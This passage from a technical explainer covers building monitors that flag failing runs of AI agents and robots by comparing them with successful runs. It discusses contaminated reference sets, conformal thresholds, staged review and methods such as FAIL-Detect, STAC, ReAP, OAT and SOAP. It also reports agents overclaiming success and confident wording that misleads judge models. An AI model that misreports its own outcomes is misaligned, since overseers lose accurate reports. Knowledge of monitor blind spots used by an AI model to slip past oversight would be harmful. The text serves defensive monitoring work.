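$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\, v I,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the measured matrix, $v$ is the average measured variance and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that chooses $\rho$ from the data, so the builder doesn't need examples of failure to tune it.

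The alternative is projection, which measures distance in fewer directions. Yeh and colleagues use PCA to reduce each step's activations to 64 numbers before training on about 100 successful runs. *ReMaD* (2026) drops low-variance directions from the Mahalanobis distance, on the grounds that they hold mostly noise, which the inverse covariance matrix would magnify.

A departure can also show up in low-variance directions. In the earlier example of two activations with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they rise together and 0.1 in the perpendicular direction. Projecting onto the high-variance direction gives the suspicious case (1, −1) a distance of zero. Shrinkage with $\rho = 0.2$ reduces its distance from 4.47 to 2.67, still more than the 2.16 of the unsuspicious case (2, 2). Shrinkage therefore seems safer unless the builder has reason to think the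 directions that projection discards are noise.

### Failures hidden in the reference set

The easiest way to find successful runs is to ask the agent which ones succeeded, but this can let failures into the reference set. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent claimed success on 331 of 361 tasks and was right about 267 of them, so 19% of the runs in a reference set built from its claims would be failures. Asking another language model to judge the runs may not help much, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that confident wording misleads such judges regardless of the actual outcome.

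Failures hidden in the reference set can distort the score. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes how several outliers can pull a fitted model toward themselves until they no longer stand out, which statisticians call masking. Suppose a reference set contains 95 correct cases with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, plus five failures, each with a value of 10. The fitted mean is then 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2.4, so a failure appears to be 4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 10.

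Robust estimates limit this effect. The best-known is the minimum covariance determinant, which Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) review in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*. It computes the mean and covariance mainly from the most tightly packed subset containing, say, 75% of the cases. In the example, the five failures would fall outside this subset. However, so would a small cluster of rare but correct behavior, and the monitor would then flag it as unusual. A regularized version works even when there are more features than cases.

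Contamination does not always damage the score much. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their reference set until they made up 30% of it. The activation score's AUROC went from 0.842 to 0.849, while the AUROC of a score based on the run's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that most steps of a run that stops early are normal, so the failed runs barely change the activation score's statistics, which are computed over steps, whereas the text score summarizes each run as a single point. The activation score might do worse with failures that affect every step. Hidden failures can also distort the threshold much more than the score, and AUROC does not measure this effect.

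### Easy cases, hard cases and new ones

Cases with a verified correct outcome tend to be easy, because the model succeeded and someone could check the result. In the customer-service corpus, only 64 of 660 runs succeeded, and they probably weren't a random sample of the tasks. Naagarajan and Streif abandoned a detection test on τ²-bench because the successful runs were too few and unrepresentative. Reference runs from a test environment may also differ from real use if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

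A monitor built from easy cases may partly measure task difficulty. In Kumar and colleagues' data, failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a long run that eventually succeeds at a hard task can look like a failure. The overall false positive rate can hide this problem. If 90% of tasks are easy, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of correct runs on easy tasks and 41% on hard ones has an overall false positive rate of 5%. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) similarly criticizes average performance figures because they mostly reflect the frequent, easy cases, while the serious risks lie in rare ones. Builders can verify some hard cases by hand and report the false positive rate for them separately.

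A reference set also needs updating as users bring new tasks. When a reviewer finds that an alarm was harmless, adding the case to the set can prevent similar alarms, just as adding a handful of conversations reduced the false alarms on Swahili. But each addition widens what counts as normal. Xu and colleagues set thresholds for two robot tasks using successful runs from each new setting, such as cleaning a spill with an unfamiliar green towel. Successful runs in difficult settings were often slow or jerky, and the researchers suggested that some should perhaps count as failures.

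OpenAI's staff faced a similar decision in June, when they let the message-board agents continue. If they had also added those runs to a monitor's reference set, the monitor would have treated such traffic as normal. It is safer to add a new case only with positive evidence that it was correct, and to record who approved it so that the team can remove it later. The team can also keep a fixed collection of known failures and check that the monitor still catches them after each update.

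Adding every unflagged case automatically is riskier. Failures that score just below the threshold enter the reference set and make later failures look more normal. Correct cases that score above the threshold are left out, so if the builder resets the threshold from the updated set, it can gradually fall and cause more false alarms.

### Setting the threshold by rank

If the features followed a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, squared Mahalanobis distances would follow a chi-squared distribution, and the builder could look up the threshold in a table. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) notes that the distances may not follow this distribution when the covariance estimate is robust. Ordinary estimates also cause this mismatch. In the example with 100 features, the chi-squared threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 135.8, but about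 97% of new correct cases would exceed it if the covariance matrix were estimated from 200 examples.

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The builder sets aside $n$ correct cases that played no part in fitting the score, computes their scores, and sorts them from lowest to highest. If $a$ is the permitted false positive rate, the threshold is the score with rank

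$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm when a new score is higher than this.

To see why the rule works, suppose that the new case is correct and comes from the same source as the $n$ held-out cases. Nothing then distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is between $k+1$ and $n+1$, which has probability

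$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le a,$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-a)$. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

The rule works only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, since otherwise no held-out score has that rank. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{1}{a} - 1,$$

so a 1% false positive rate needs at least 99 held-out cases and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. With exactly 99 cases, the 1% threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. With 98, the rule asks for the 99th of 98 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) ran into this limit in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. When they used at most 50 verified images to set a 1% threshold, they detected no outliers at all.

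The minimum number of held-out cases is also too small for a dependable threshold. The 1% figure is an average over the sets of held-out cases the builder might have drawn. With 99 cases and no ties, the threshold's actual false positive rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1% and a 14% chance of exceeding 2%. Kumar and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which gives 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. Certifying 1% this way takes at least 299 held-out successes with no false alarms. They had 290 successes in all, and certified rates of 5%, 10% and 20% instead. At the 10% setting, their monitor flagged 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42.3% of failures.

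Failures hidden among the held-out cases raise the threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out cases are failures and all of them score higher than every correct case. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate is then the tenth-highest score, which belongs to a failure. A new failure of the same kind has a 10 in 51 chance of exceeding it, so the monitor catches only about 20% of failures even though its score separates them perfectly from correct cases.

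Bashari and colleagues measured this effect on six image datasets. With 5% contamination and a 1% target, the actual false positive rate was 0.4%, and a clean held-out set would have nearly doubled the share of outliers detected. Deleting the top 5% of scores pushed the false positive rate to 3.6%, because it also removed correct cases. Having someone check the 50 highest scores and remove only the confirmed outliers worked better. It raised detection by 79% with a false positive rate of 0.8%, so a few hours of checking can be well worth the time. Hidden failures that score lower than correct cases have the opposite effect, pulling the threshold down and causing extra false alarms.

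### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave every case a random score would satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of failures at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor that Kumar and colleagues certified at a 10% false positive rate caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks. Those failures tended to end quickly, without visible irregularity.

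The guarantee also assumes that new correct cases resemble the held-out ones. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger model for planning, the false positive rate tripled. Xu and colleagues found that on physical robots, thresholds set in familiar conditions could flag most runs in new conditions, including successful ones. Both teams recommend recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting, so the monitor has no reliable threshold until enough of those runs have been collected.

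A change can make the threshold wrong while leaving the ranking of cases largely intact. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random, AUROC fell only from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference set, and fitting a new set raised it to 0.814. But AUROC doesn't measure how many correct runs now exceed the old threshold. A better warning sign is the share of all cases that trigger alarms, which is close to the false positive rate when failures are rare. If it rises from 1% to 3%, either the threshold is out of date or failures have become more common, and someone has to examine the alarms to find out which. A fall is easier to overlook, but it may mean the monitor has stopped catching failures.

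Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. Yeh and colleagues set their threshold from the pooled steps of about 20 held-out runs. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so several hundred of them carry less information than the same number of independent cases. The resulting false-alarm rate is also per step, and because a run contains many steps, the chance of at least one false alarm during a run is higher.

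### Rare failures and repeated checks

When failures are rare, even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 1% false positive rate and 45% recall, and one run in 10,000 fails. Over a million runs, it catches 45 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 correct runs. Only 45 of its 10,044 alarms are real, a precision of about 0.45%. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours.

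Even if the monitor caught all 100 failures, precision would still be only about 1%. For half the alarms to be real at 45% recall, the monitor could flag only 45 correct runs, or about one in 22,000. To set a threshold that strict, the conformal rule needs at least 22,000 held-out correct runs.

Most alarms are still false at less extreme failure rates. Naagarajan and Streif calculated the precision of a detector that combined activations with two other signals. At a 10% false positive rate, it had 63% recall, which gives a precision of 25% if one run in 20 fails and 6% if one in 100 does. Tightening the threshold to a 5% false positive rate reduced recall to 58% and raised precision to 38% and 10%, respectively. They suggest choosing the threshold based on how many alarms the operations team can handle.

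An alarm with low precision can still be useful. In the example of a million runs, a flagged run has about one chance in 223 of being a failure, compared with one in 10,000 for a run picked at random. Reviewers who start with flagged runs find about 45 times as many failures per hour.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, as they did over the ten attempts per task in Gao's experiment. With 100 independent checks per run, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct run is

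$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Real checks are seldom independent, because a correct run that looks odd at one step often looks odd at the next. This usually lowers the false-alarm rate for the whole run, but the builder can't calculate by how much from the single-step rate. If the checks were independent, keeping the whole-run rate to 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% per check, and therefore about 10,000 held-out steps. It is simpler to score each run by its highest step score and apply the conformal rule to runs. The minimum is then 99 successful runs, however many checks each contains. Some robot monitors refine this by varying the threshold over the course of the run.

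### Reviewing alarms in stages

A single monitor can seldom be precise enough while using little compute, so developers can use a lightweight monitor to choose cases for a slower, more resource-intensive review. The customer-service monitor suits the first stage because it reuses activations that the agent has already computed and scores a run in about a millisecond or less. Suppose a reviewer examines the 10,044 alarms from the million runs, recognizes 90% of the real failures among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 41 real failures and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 0.45% to 29%, and the reviewer has examined only 1% of the runs. The reviewer never sees the 55 failures that the first monitor missed. A looser first threshold would catch more of them but send more runs to the reviewer.

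This calculation is optimistic if harmless runs that look odd to the monitor also look odd to the reviewer. The reviewer needs different evidence from the monitor, and the transcript may not provide it. Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether each run had succeeded. It called 99% of them failures, and its confidence ranked runs no better than chance. They also report that no pairing of the five judges and five prompting strategies in Advani's study exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. A successful run in these tasks can end in the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. A reviewer who can inspect the database is more likely to tell them apart, but this takes more work.

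Kumar and colleagues tested a staged system on their desktop agent. When the alarm sounded, a stronger model acting as supervisor examined the task and recent steps, then either gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. The alarm sounded on 38 of 70 previously failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 succeeded with this system. The same number succeeded when the team reran all 70 with the stronger model as planner. There were also false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs, and eight of those tasks failed when the team reran them with the supervisor. The net gain was 15 tasks, which raised the share solved from 80.3% to 84.5%. Stopping the agent at each alarm, with the threshold at a 10% false positive rate, would have lowered the share to 72.3%.

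About a fifth of that agent's runs failed, so the result doesn't show that the same approach helps when failures are one in 10,000. If false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, intervening automatically can do more harm than good, even if it has only a small chance of spoiling each good run it interrupts. Pausing for review is then safer, provided the task can wait.

Reviewers also need to know which alarms to examine first. A case's anomaly score may have little to do with how much harm it could cause. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* proposes sorting detected failures by severity, because analysts otherwise put as much effort into trivial anomalies as into critical ones. By that logic, a mildly unusual run that can transfer money might deserve attention before a bizarre one that can only read public web pages.

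### Pooling evidence

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. Kumar and colleagues use a running total called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each step their monitor combines six signals, such as how much text the agent produced and how far the new screen differs from the predicted one, into a number $S_t$ that is roughly zero for ordinary steps. It then updates the total,

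$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches the threshold, 16.97 for the certified 10% rate. Starting from zero, one step with a score of 10 raises the total to 9.5, which then shrinks by half a point with each ordinary step. Seventeen steps in a row with a score of 1.5 add up to 17 and trigger the alarm, though none of them is remarkable alone. This suits agents that get stuck, but a failure that is over in three steps may never accumulate enough evidence.

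Another method, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only if a robot's observations have been unusual over a short period and its proposed actions have also been uncertain. This avoids alarms about unfamiliar scenes that the robot handles with confidence, but it also misses failures in which the robot is confident in the wrong action. If each signal had a 1% false positive rate and the two were independent, the combined rate would be 0.01%. However, unfamiliar scenes tend to make actions uncertain too, so the guaranteed limit remains 1%.

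The number of alarms across many runs can reveal a failure that no single alarm would establish. Suppose a service completes 10,000 independent runs a day and its monitor has a 1% false positive rate. On a day without failures, the monitor raises about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. If 200 runs fail in the same new way and the monitor catches 45% of them, the count rises to about 188, far outside the usual range. Reviewers can then group the day's alarms by similarity and examine a few from each group to learn whether the cause is a failure or a harmless change, such as a new kind of customer. A failure that happens only once adds at most one alarm, so the daily count won't reveal it.

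## Monitoring whole runs of robots and software agents

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) argues that detectors that judge inputs one at a time don't fully capture failures that come from several related errors along a run. An open gripper, for example, is normal while a robot reaches for an object but suggests a failure when the robot should be carrying one. A score computed from a single input can't distinguish the two cases unless the input also shows how far the task has progressed. Small errors can also accumulate. A robot that drifts another millimeter off course at each step can look normal at every step, yet after 50 steps it is 5 cm from where it should be. If its training never covered that position, its next actions are likely to be worse. Similarly, opening a web page is an ordinary step for a software agent, but opening the same page for the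 tenth time is not.

Many robots learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and a network, called the robot's policy, learns to choose the actions they chose. Nearly all the demonstrations are successful, so the builder of a monitor can use them as a reference set without collecting more data.

### A threshold that changes with time

FAIL-Detect, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, reduces each moment of a run to a single score and compares it with a threshold that varies over the run. Their most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a flow, a network that learns to turn data into random noise. During training, the builder takes an observation $O$ from a successful run (features from the camera images plus the state of the robot), draws Gaussian noise $Z$ of the same size, and mixes them into $O + s(Z - O)$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1. Given the mixture and $s$, the network $f$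 learns to predict the direction $Z - O$. At runtime the monitor takes one step from the new observation toward the noise and measures the size of the result:

$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2.$$

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation will map to a point typical of Gaussian noise, and an unfamiliar one to a point farther out. The score also avoids a normalizing flow's volume correction, which is hard to estimate when $O$ contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

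The arithmetic suggests a slightly different explanation. At $s = 0$ the mixture is just the observation, which carries no information about the noise if the two are independent. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$, so $\hat{Z}$ is zero. A well-trained network should come close to this on familiar observations and be less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The score therefore mostly measures how badly the network performs outside its training data.

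Random network distillation relies on the same effect more directly. The builder freezes a network with random weights, then trains a second network to copy its outputs on observations and actions from successful runs. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs. The random network computes nothing useful, but the second network has learned to copy it only on normal data, so it should copy it badly elsewhere. As with an autoencoder, the method fails if the second network generalizes well enough to copy the outputs accurately on failures too.

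To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues divide a set of held-out successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a width $w_t$ that reflects how much scores vary at that time. For each run $i$ in the second group, with score $S_i(t)$, the builder finds the largest excess over the mean, measured in widths:

$$D_i = \max_t \frac{S_i(t) - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

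Applying the conformal rule from the previous section to these numbers gives a multiplier $m$, and the threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + m\,w_t$. A new run crosses this threshold at some point only if its largest excess is greater than $m$, so the bound on false alarms covers the whole run.

Suppose scores average 2 with a width of 1 while the robot reaches for a part, and 10 with a width of 4 while it inserts the part. If each threshold is the average plus 1.5 times the width, the thresholds are 3.5 for reaching and 16 for insertion. A constant threshold would have to be near 16 to avoid false alarms during insertion, so a score of 9 during reaching would not trigger an alarm.

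This scheme's thresholds depend on elapsed time, so if a robot starts late but otherwise does everything right, the monitor compares each phase of its work with the threshold for a later one. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) also consider thresholds that depend on the fraction of the run completed, or on which of a few stages it has reached. These suit runs of different lengths better, but a live monitor has to estimate the run's progress because the end time isn't known in advance.

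Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer from one robot arm to another. In half of the tests, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through the run. They also tested it on real robots folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Guessing would give 50%, and FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. However, these averages use whichever score did best in each setting, and a builder without failures to test on couldn't have known which one to pick. The logpZO score was the most dependable, ranking among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the robots.

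The alarms came early enough to be useful. In simulation, logpZO was among the three fastest methods in seven of eight settings, and on average it raised its alarm before a successful run would have finished. Alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the square slipping out of the gripper. But the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images. The monitor could then miss a failure that shows up only in the images.

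The real-robot tests also had very few runs for calibration. On the spill task, Xu and colleagues used 12 to 18 successful runs to set the multiplier, but guaranteeing their target false positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs. With 12 runs, even using the highest value guarantees only that the rate is at most 7.7%.

### Comparing one plan with the next

A monitor can also check the robot's planned actions. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part, and then plan again. If a robot plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. When the robot is working correctly, the two plans should roughly agree on those moments. Disagreement can be a warning sign, because a robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may well hit it.

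These policies sample their plans randomly and may have several good options, so the comparison has to allow for chance. Agia's method, STAC, samples a batch of plans at each planning step and measures the statistical distance between the new batch and the previous one over the time steps both cover. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Agia set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

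Agia tested STAC on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes and proportions, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from successful runs flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successes. STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes. This is good evidence for monitoring a robot's behavior as well as its surroundings, at least when failures are erratic.

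A robot's plans can stay consistent while it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Agia's full system, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or video. This model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or this model does. Adding the model raised recall on these failures to 93%, but also increased the false positive rate by seven percentage points.

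The vision-language model needs no reference set, because it relies on general knowledge from its training, but it does need video of the run. On the box task, GPT-4o flagged every run when given a single image. With video, it caught 77% of failures and correctly passed 91% of successes. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. With so few runs, a single run changes either rate by ten percentage points.

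Xu and colleagues got worse results from STAC, which they tested without the vision-language model. In nearly all their simulated settings, it raised its alarm only after an average successful run would have ended. This may be because STAC relies on a running total. Suppose each step normally adds 1 and successful runs take up to 120 steps, which makes the threshold about 120. A failing run that is no more erratic than usual will cross it only at step 120, so a simple time limit would work as well. A run that adds 3 per step will cross it at step 40. STAC is therefore quick only when plans become much more erratic than usual, as they apparently did in Agia's box tests, where it detected failures several seconds sooner than the vision-language model.

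In Xu and colleagues' tests, STAC raised alarms earlier when its threshold varied with time. On the square-peg task, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, while successful runs took 151 steps on average. But the change lowered their weighted accuracy measure in three of eight settings. STAC is also slow to compute. Sampling 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, while logpZO took about 0.04 seconds.

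FIPER, the method of Römer and colleagues that requires both unusual observations and uncertain actions, also samples a batch of plans but measures their spread. It measures the novelty of observations by random network distillation on the policy's internal features. To measure uncertainty, it divides the range of possible actions into bins and computes the entropy of the sampled actions, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the bins. It computes this entropy for each future moment in the plan and adds up the results.

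Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because it can distinguish a robot with two clear options from one with no clear plan. Suppose half the sampled plans steer to −1 and half to +1, to pass an obstacle on either side. The variance is 1, and the entropy is 1 bit because the actions fall equally into two bins. If the actions were instead spread evenly over 16 bins between −1.73 and 1.73, the variance would still be about 1, but the entropy would be 4 bits.

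Sentinel raises an alarm on either of its two signals, which catches more kinds of failure, while FIPER requires both of its signals, which reduces false alarms. The better choice depends on how often the robot meets unfamiliar places that it can handle, and on how much trouble interrupting it causes.

### How much failed runs help

Liu and colleagues compared several of these methods in simulation, using four policies for robots that follow written instructions (OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and Fast-WAM). Their own monitor, ReAP, has two parts. One learns from successful and failed runs to recognize failure in the current camera images, and the other predicts how risky the situation will be after the robot's next planned actions. SAFE is a classifier trained on a policy's activations from successful and failed runs. Liu and colleagues describe the other three methods in the table as detecting departures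 from successful runs. The table shows balanced accuracies, averaged over thresholds set to target false positive rates between 5% and 25%.

| Method | Described as learning from | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Successful runs | 0.808 | 0.866 | 0.815 | 0.597 |
| Random network distillation | Successful runs | 0.715 | 0.874 | 0.733 | 0.585 |
| logpZO | Successful runs | 0.531 | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.561 |
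| SAFE (simpler version) | Both | 0.687 | 0.869 | 0.668 | 0.559 |
| ReAP | Both | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.785 | 0.779 |

FIPER or random network distillation had the best balanced accuracy for three of the four policies, so access to failures did not guarantee a better monitor. But for Fast-WAM, the three methods that used no failures did little better than guessing, while ReAP reached 0.779. The results also varied a lot from task to task. On real robots, FIPER matched ReAP's 0.800 at picking up cubes but scored only 0.513 at folding cloth, compared with 0.713 for ReAP.

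ReAP's clearest advantage was that it raised alarms earlier. With OpenVLA, its average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. Liu and colleagues also found ReAP best for all four policies on a measure that combines accuracy with early warning. This measure matters more than balanced accuracy when a late alarm is useless, for example because the robot has already dropped a glass.

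*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a much larger benefit from failed runs. Park, Li and colleagues trained a detector on successful and failed runs, with labels only for whole runs. When it monitored robots controlled by π0.5 on the VLABench benchmark, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.856 on familiar tasks. Five methods that normally need only correct examples, including Mahalanobis distance, random network distillation and logpZO, scored between 0.535 and 0.642.

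However, Park and colleagues gave the five methods failed runs as well, to make the comparison fair to all the methods, so these were not tests of detectors built only from correct behavior. Each method scored a step by its distance from successful runs minus its distance from failed runs. The subtraction could have lowered their scores, because most steps of a failed run are ordinary. A normal step is therefore often close to both sets, and subtracting can cancel much of the signal. The low scores are also specific to that setting. With π0 on another benchmark, the same version of the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.788.

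Park and colleagues' detector learns to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one, without being told which step should score highest. A second part of the training pushes scores up after the point where they rise most sharply. When every step of a failed run was labeled as a failure instead, balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower. Failed runs are therefore useful mainly to a method that can work out which parts went wrong.

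Learning from failures doesn't remove the dependence on familiar conditions either. On real robots handling cubes, the simpler version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 on familiar tasks and 0.797 on a new one. Another version fell from 0.846 to 0.595 on kitchen tasks. Park and colleagues' own detector stayed accurate on those, but fell from 0.856 to 0.713 on new VLABench tasks. With OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis version fell from 0.670 to 0.513. All these figures are averages over thresholds chosen to target false positive rates of 15–25%, so a user who wants fewer false alarms should expect lower recall.

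Park and colleagues also tested a vision-language model as a live monitor, with less success than Agia had. With OpenVLA, Qwen3-VL-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.712, compared with 0.843 for their detector, and it took 2.3 seconds per step. It flagged a run if it judged even one frame to be a failure, which gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. The model was also small, so this result is weak evidence of what a stronger one could do.

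### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Software agents may take different actions at the same step of different runs. The third step may be a web search in one run and a calculation in another, so an average score at step three means little. A monitor for such agents has to learn how one step normally leads to the next.

OAT, which Yeh and colleagues published in July 2026, does this with a neural controlled differential equation. OAT draws a smooth curve $X$ through the compressed activations of a run's steps, from the user's request at time 0 to the last step at time 1. A hidden state $z$ then moves along with the curve:

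$$z(u) = z(0) + \int_0^u f(v, z(v))\, dX(v).$$

When the run changes slightly, the network $f$ determines how the hidden state changes in response. OAT reconstructs each step's activations from the hidden state at that time and uses the squared reconstruction error as the step's anomaly score. Training on successful runs makes these errors small for steps that follow one another in the usual way.

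An ordinary differential equation would start from the user's request and predict a single path, but there are usually several good ways to do a task. OAT takes the actual run as input, so it can follow whichever way the agent chose. But this means that, as with autoencoders, if the hidden state is large enough, $f$ could pass on every movement of the curve, and OAT would then reconstruct both good and bad steps perfectly. The method works only if training produces an $f$ that is less general than copying.

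Yeh and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require calling software tools. The agent succeeded in 103 runs and failed in 100. They dropped 12 failures that weren't the agent's fault or had empty logs, and marked by hand the steps that contributed to each of the other 88. On average, a failed run had about seven steps, and they marked one or two of them. They trained OAT on about 80 of the successful runs and used the rest to decide when to stop training and to set the threshold.

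OAT's main result is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.435. A one-class SVM and an isolation forest, which score each step by itself, both reached 0.411. The difference is even smaller at similar recall. When OAT flagged the three highest-scoring steps of each run, its F1 was 0.420 and its recall was 0.706, close to the SVM's recall of 0.695. OAT's AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.589 for the isolation forest. Modeling the order of steps seems to help, but only a little on these short runs.

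OAT beat language models by much more. When asked to find the faulty steps, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.212 and GPT-5 had 0.181. Both were weak baselines, since choosing one step at random gave 0.255. OAT also took about 7 milliseconds per run once it had the activations, compared with 4 seconds for GPT-4o and 40 for GPT-5.

Yeh and colleagues then applied OAT to Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on GPT-4o. The AUROC was higher, at 0.758, although the task was less familiar. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Who&When runs are longer and the labels mark only the first decisive error in each. To compensate for GPT-4o's different writing style, the researchers also adjusted the new activations so that their covariances matched those of the training data. They estimated this adjustment without labels, but they used the Who&When runs themselves, so the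 higher figure depended on data from failed runs. When they left the runs under test out of the estimate, all the results were worse. Even with the full adjustment, the three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error in only 45% of runs.

All of these tests use runs already known to have failed. They measure whether OAT can find the bad steps in such a run, but don't show how often it would raise an alarm during a successful one. OAT's AUROC therefore can't be compared with the 0.787 of the customer-service monitor, which separated failed runs from successful ones. As described, OAT also can't give a live warning, because it needs the total number of steps to place each step between 0 and 1, and its smooth curve at any point depends on later steps.

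The threshold has a conformal guarantee that at most 20% of normal steps will be flagged, but this is weaker than it sounds because steps within a run are not independent, as the previous section explained, and the runs that set the threshold had already influenced the training. The guarantee also covers only normal steps from successful runs. When OAT examines a failed run, the guarantee does not cover sensible steps taken after an early mistake, because they respond to situations that may never arise in a successful run.

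### When the consequences look worse than the mistake

An agent that clicks on the wrong link may spend the next ten steps trying to recover. The click looks ordinary, but the error messages and repeated attempts that follow look strange, so a detector that picks the strangest step will pick one of those instead of the click. This matters most to someone trying to fix the agent, but it also delays a live alarm, because the early mistake may not stand out enough to trigger one.

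Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, propose a method called SOAP that passes the blame backward. Let $S_i$ be the anomaly score of step $i$. SOAP measures how much attention a language model pays to step $i$ when it reads each later step $t$, and uses this as a weight $a_{i,t}$. The new score is

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\, \frac{\sum_{t>i} a_{i,t} S_t}{\sum_{t>i} a_{i,t}},$$

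where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. A wrong click with a score of 2 would overtake a failed retry with a score of 3 if the later steps that depend on the click had an average score of 4, $\gamma$ was 0.6, and nothing strange followed the retry. The click's score would rise to 4.4. Like OAT, SOAP can do this only after the later steps have happened.

SOAP's reference set consists of failed runs whose individual steps are unlabeled. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP treats the common pattern in these runs as normal, much as other detectors treat the common pattern in successful runs. It finds the main directions of the steps' activations, selects a range of those directions, and gives a high score to any step whose activations have only a small component along them.

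On the short runs in Who&When, SOAP identified the decisive step in 47.6% of cases and OAT in 16.7%. These runs have at most ten steps, so guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, and OAT did only slightly better. The gap was much smaller on the largest benchmark, where SOAP scored 61.8% and OAT 56.5%. Passing blame backward raised SOAP's accuracy on the short runs from 39.2% to 47.6%, but added less than half a percentage point on the largest benchmark.

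Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues present this as evidence that failed runs are more useful than successful ones for finding errors. That may be true, but SOAP was also tuned on labeled errors, and OAT was not. The researchers set aside a fifth of the runs, with the decisive steps labeled, and used them to choose the range of directions, the layers and the value of $\gamma$. The choice of directions made a large difference. Before any blame was passed backward, the selected range gave 39.2% accuracy on the short runs, compared with 12.2% when using all the directions and 12.7% when using only the strongest. Without labeled errors, a builder could not have known which range to use.

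## Checking whether an output arose for the usual reason

The scores described so far measure how unusual a case is, but not whether the unusual part affected the model's output. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, researchers at ARC, proposed checking this directly by finding what explains a model's behavior on the reference set and then testing whether the same explanation accounts for its output in a new case.

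### The diamond in the vault

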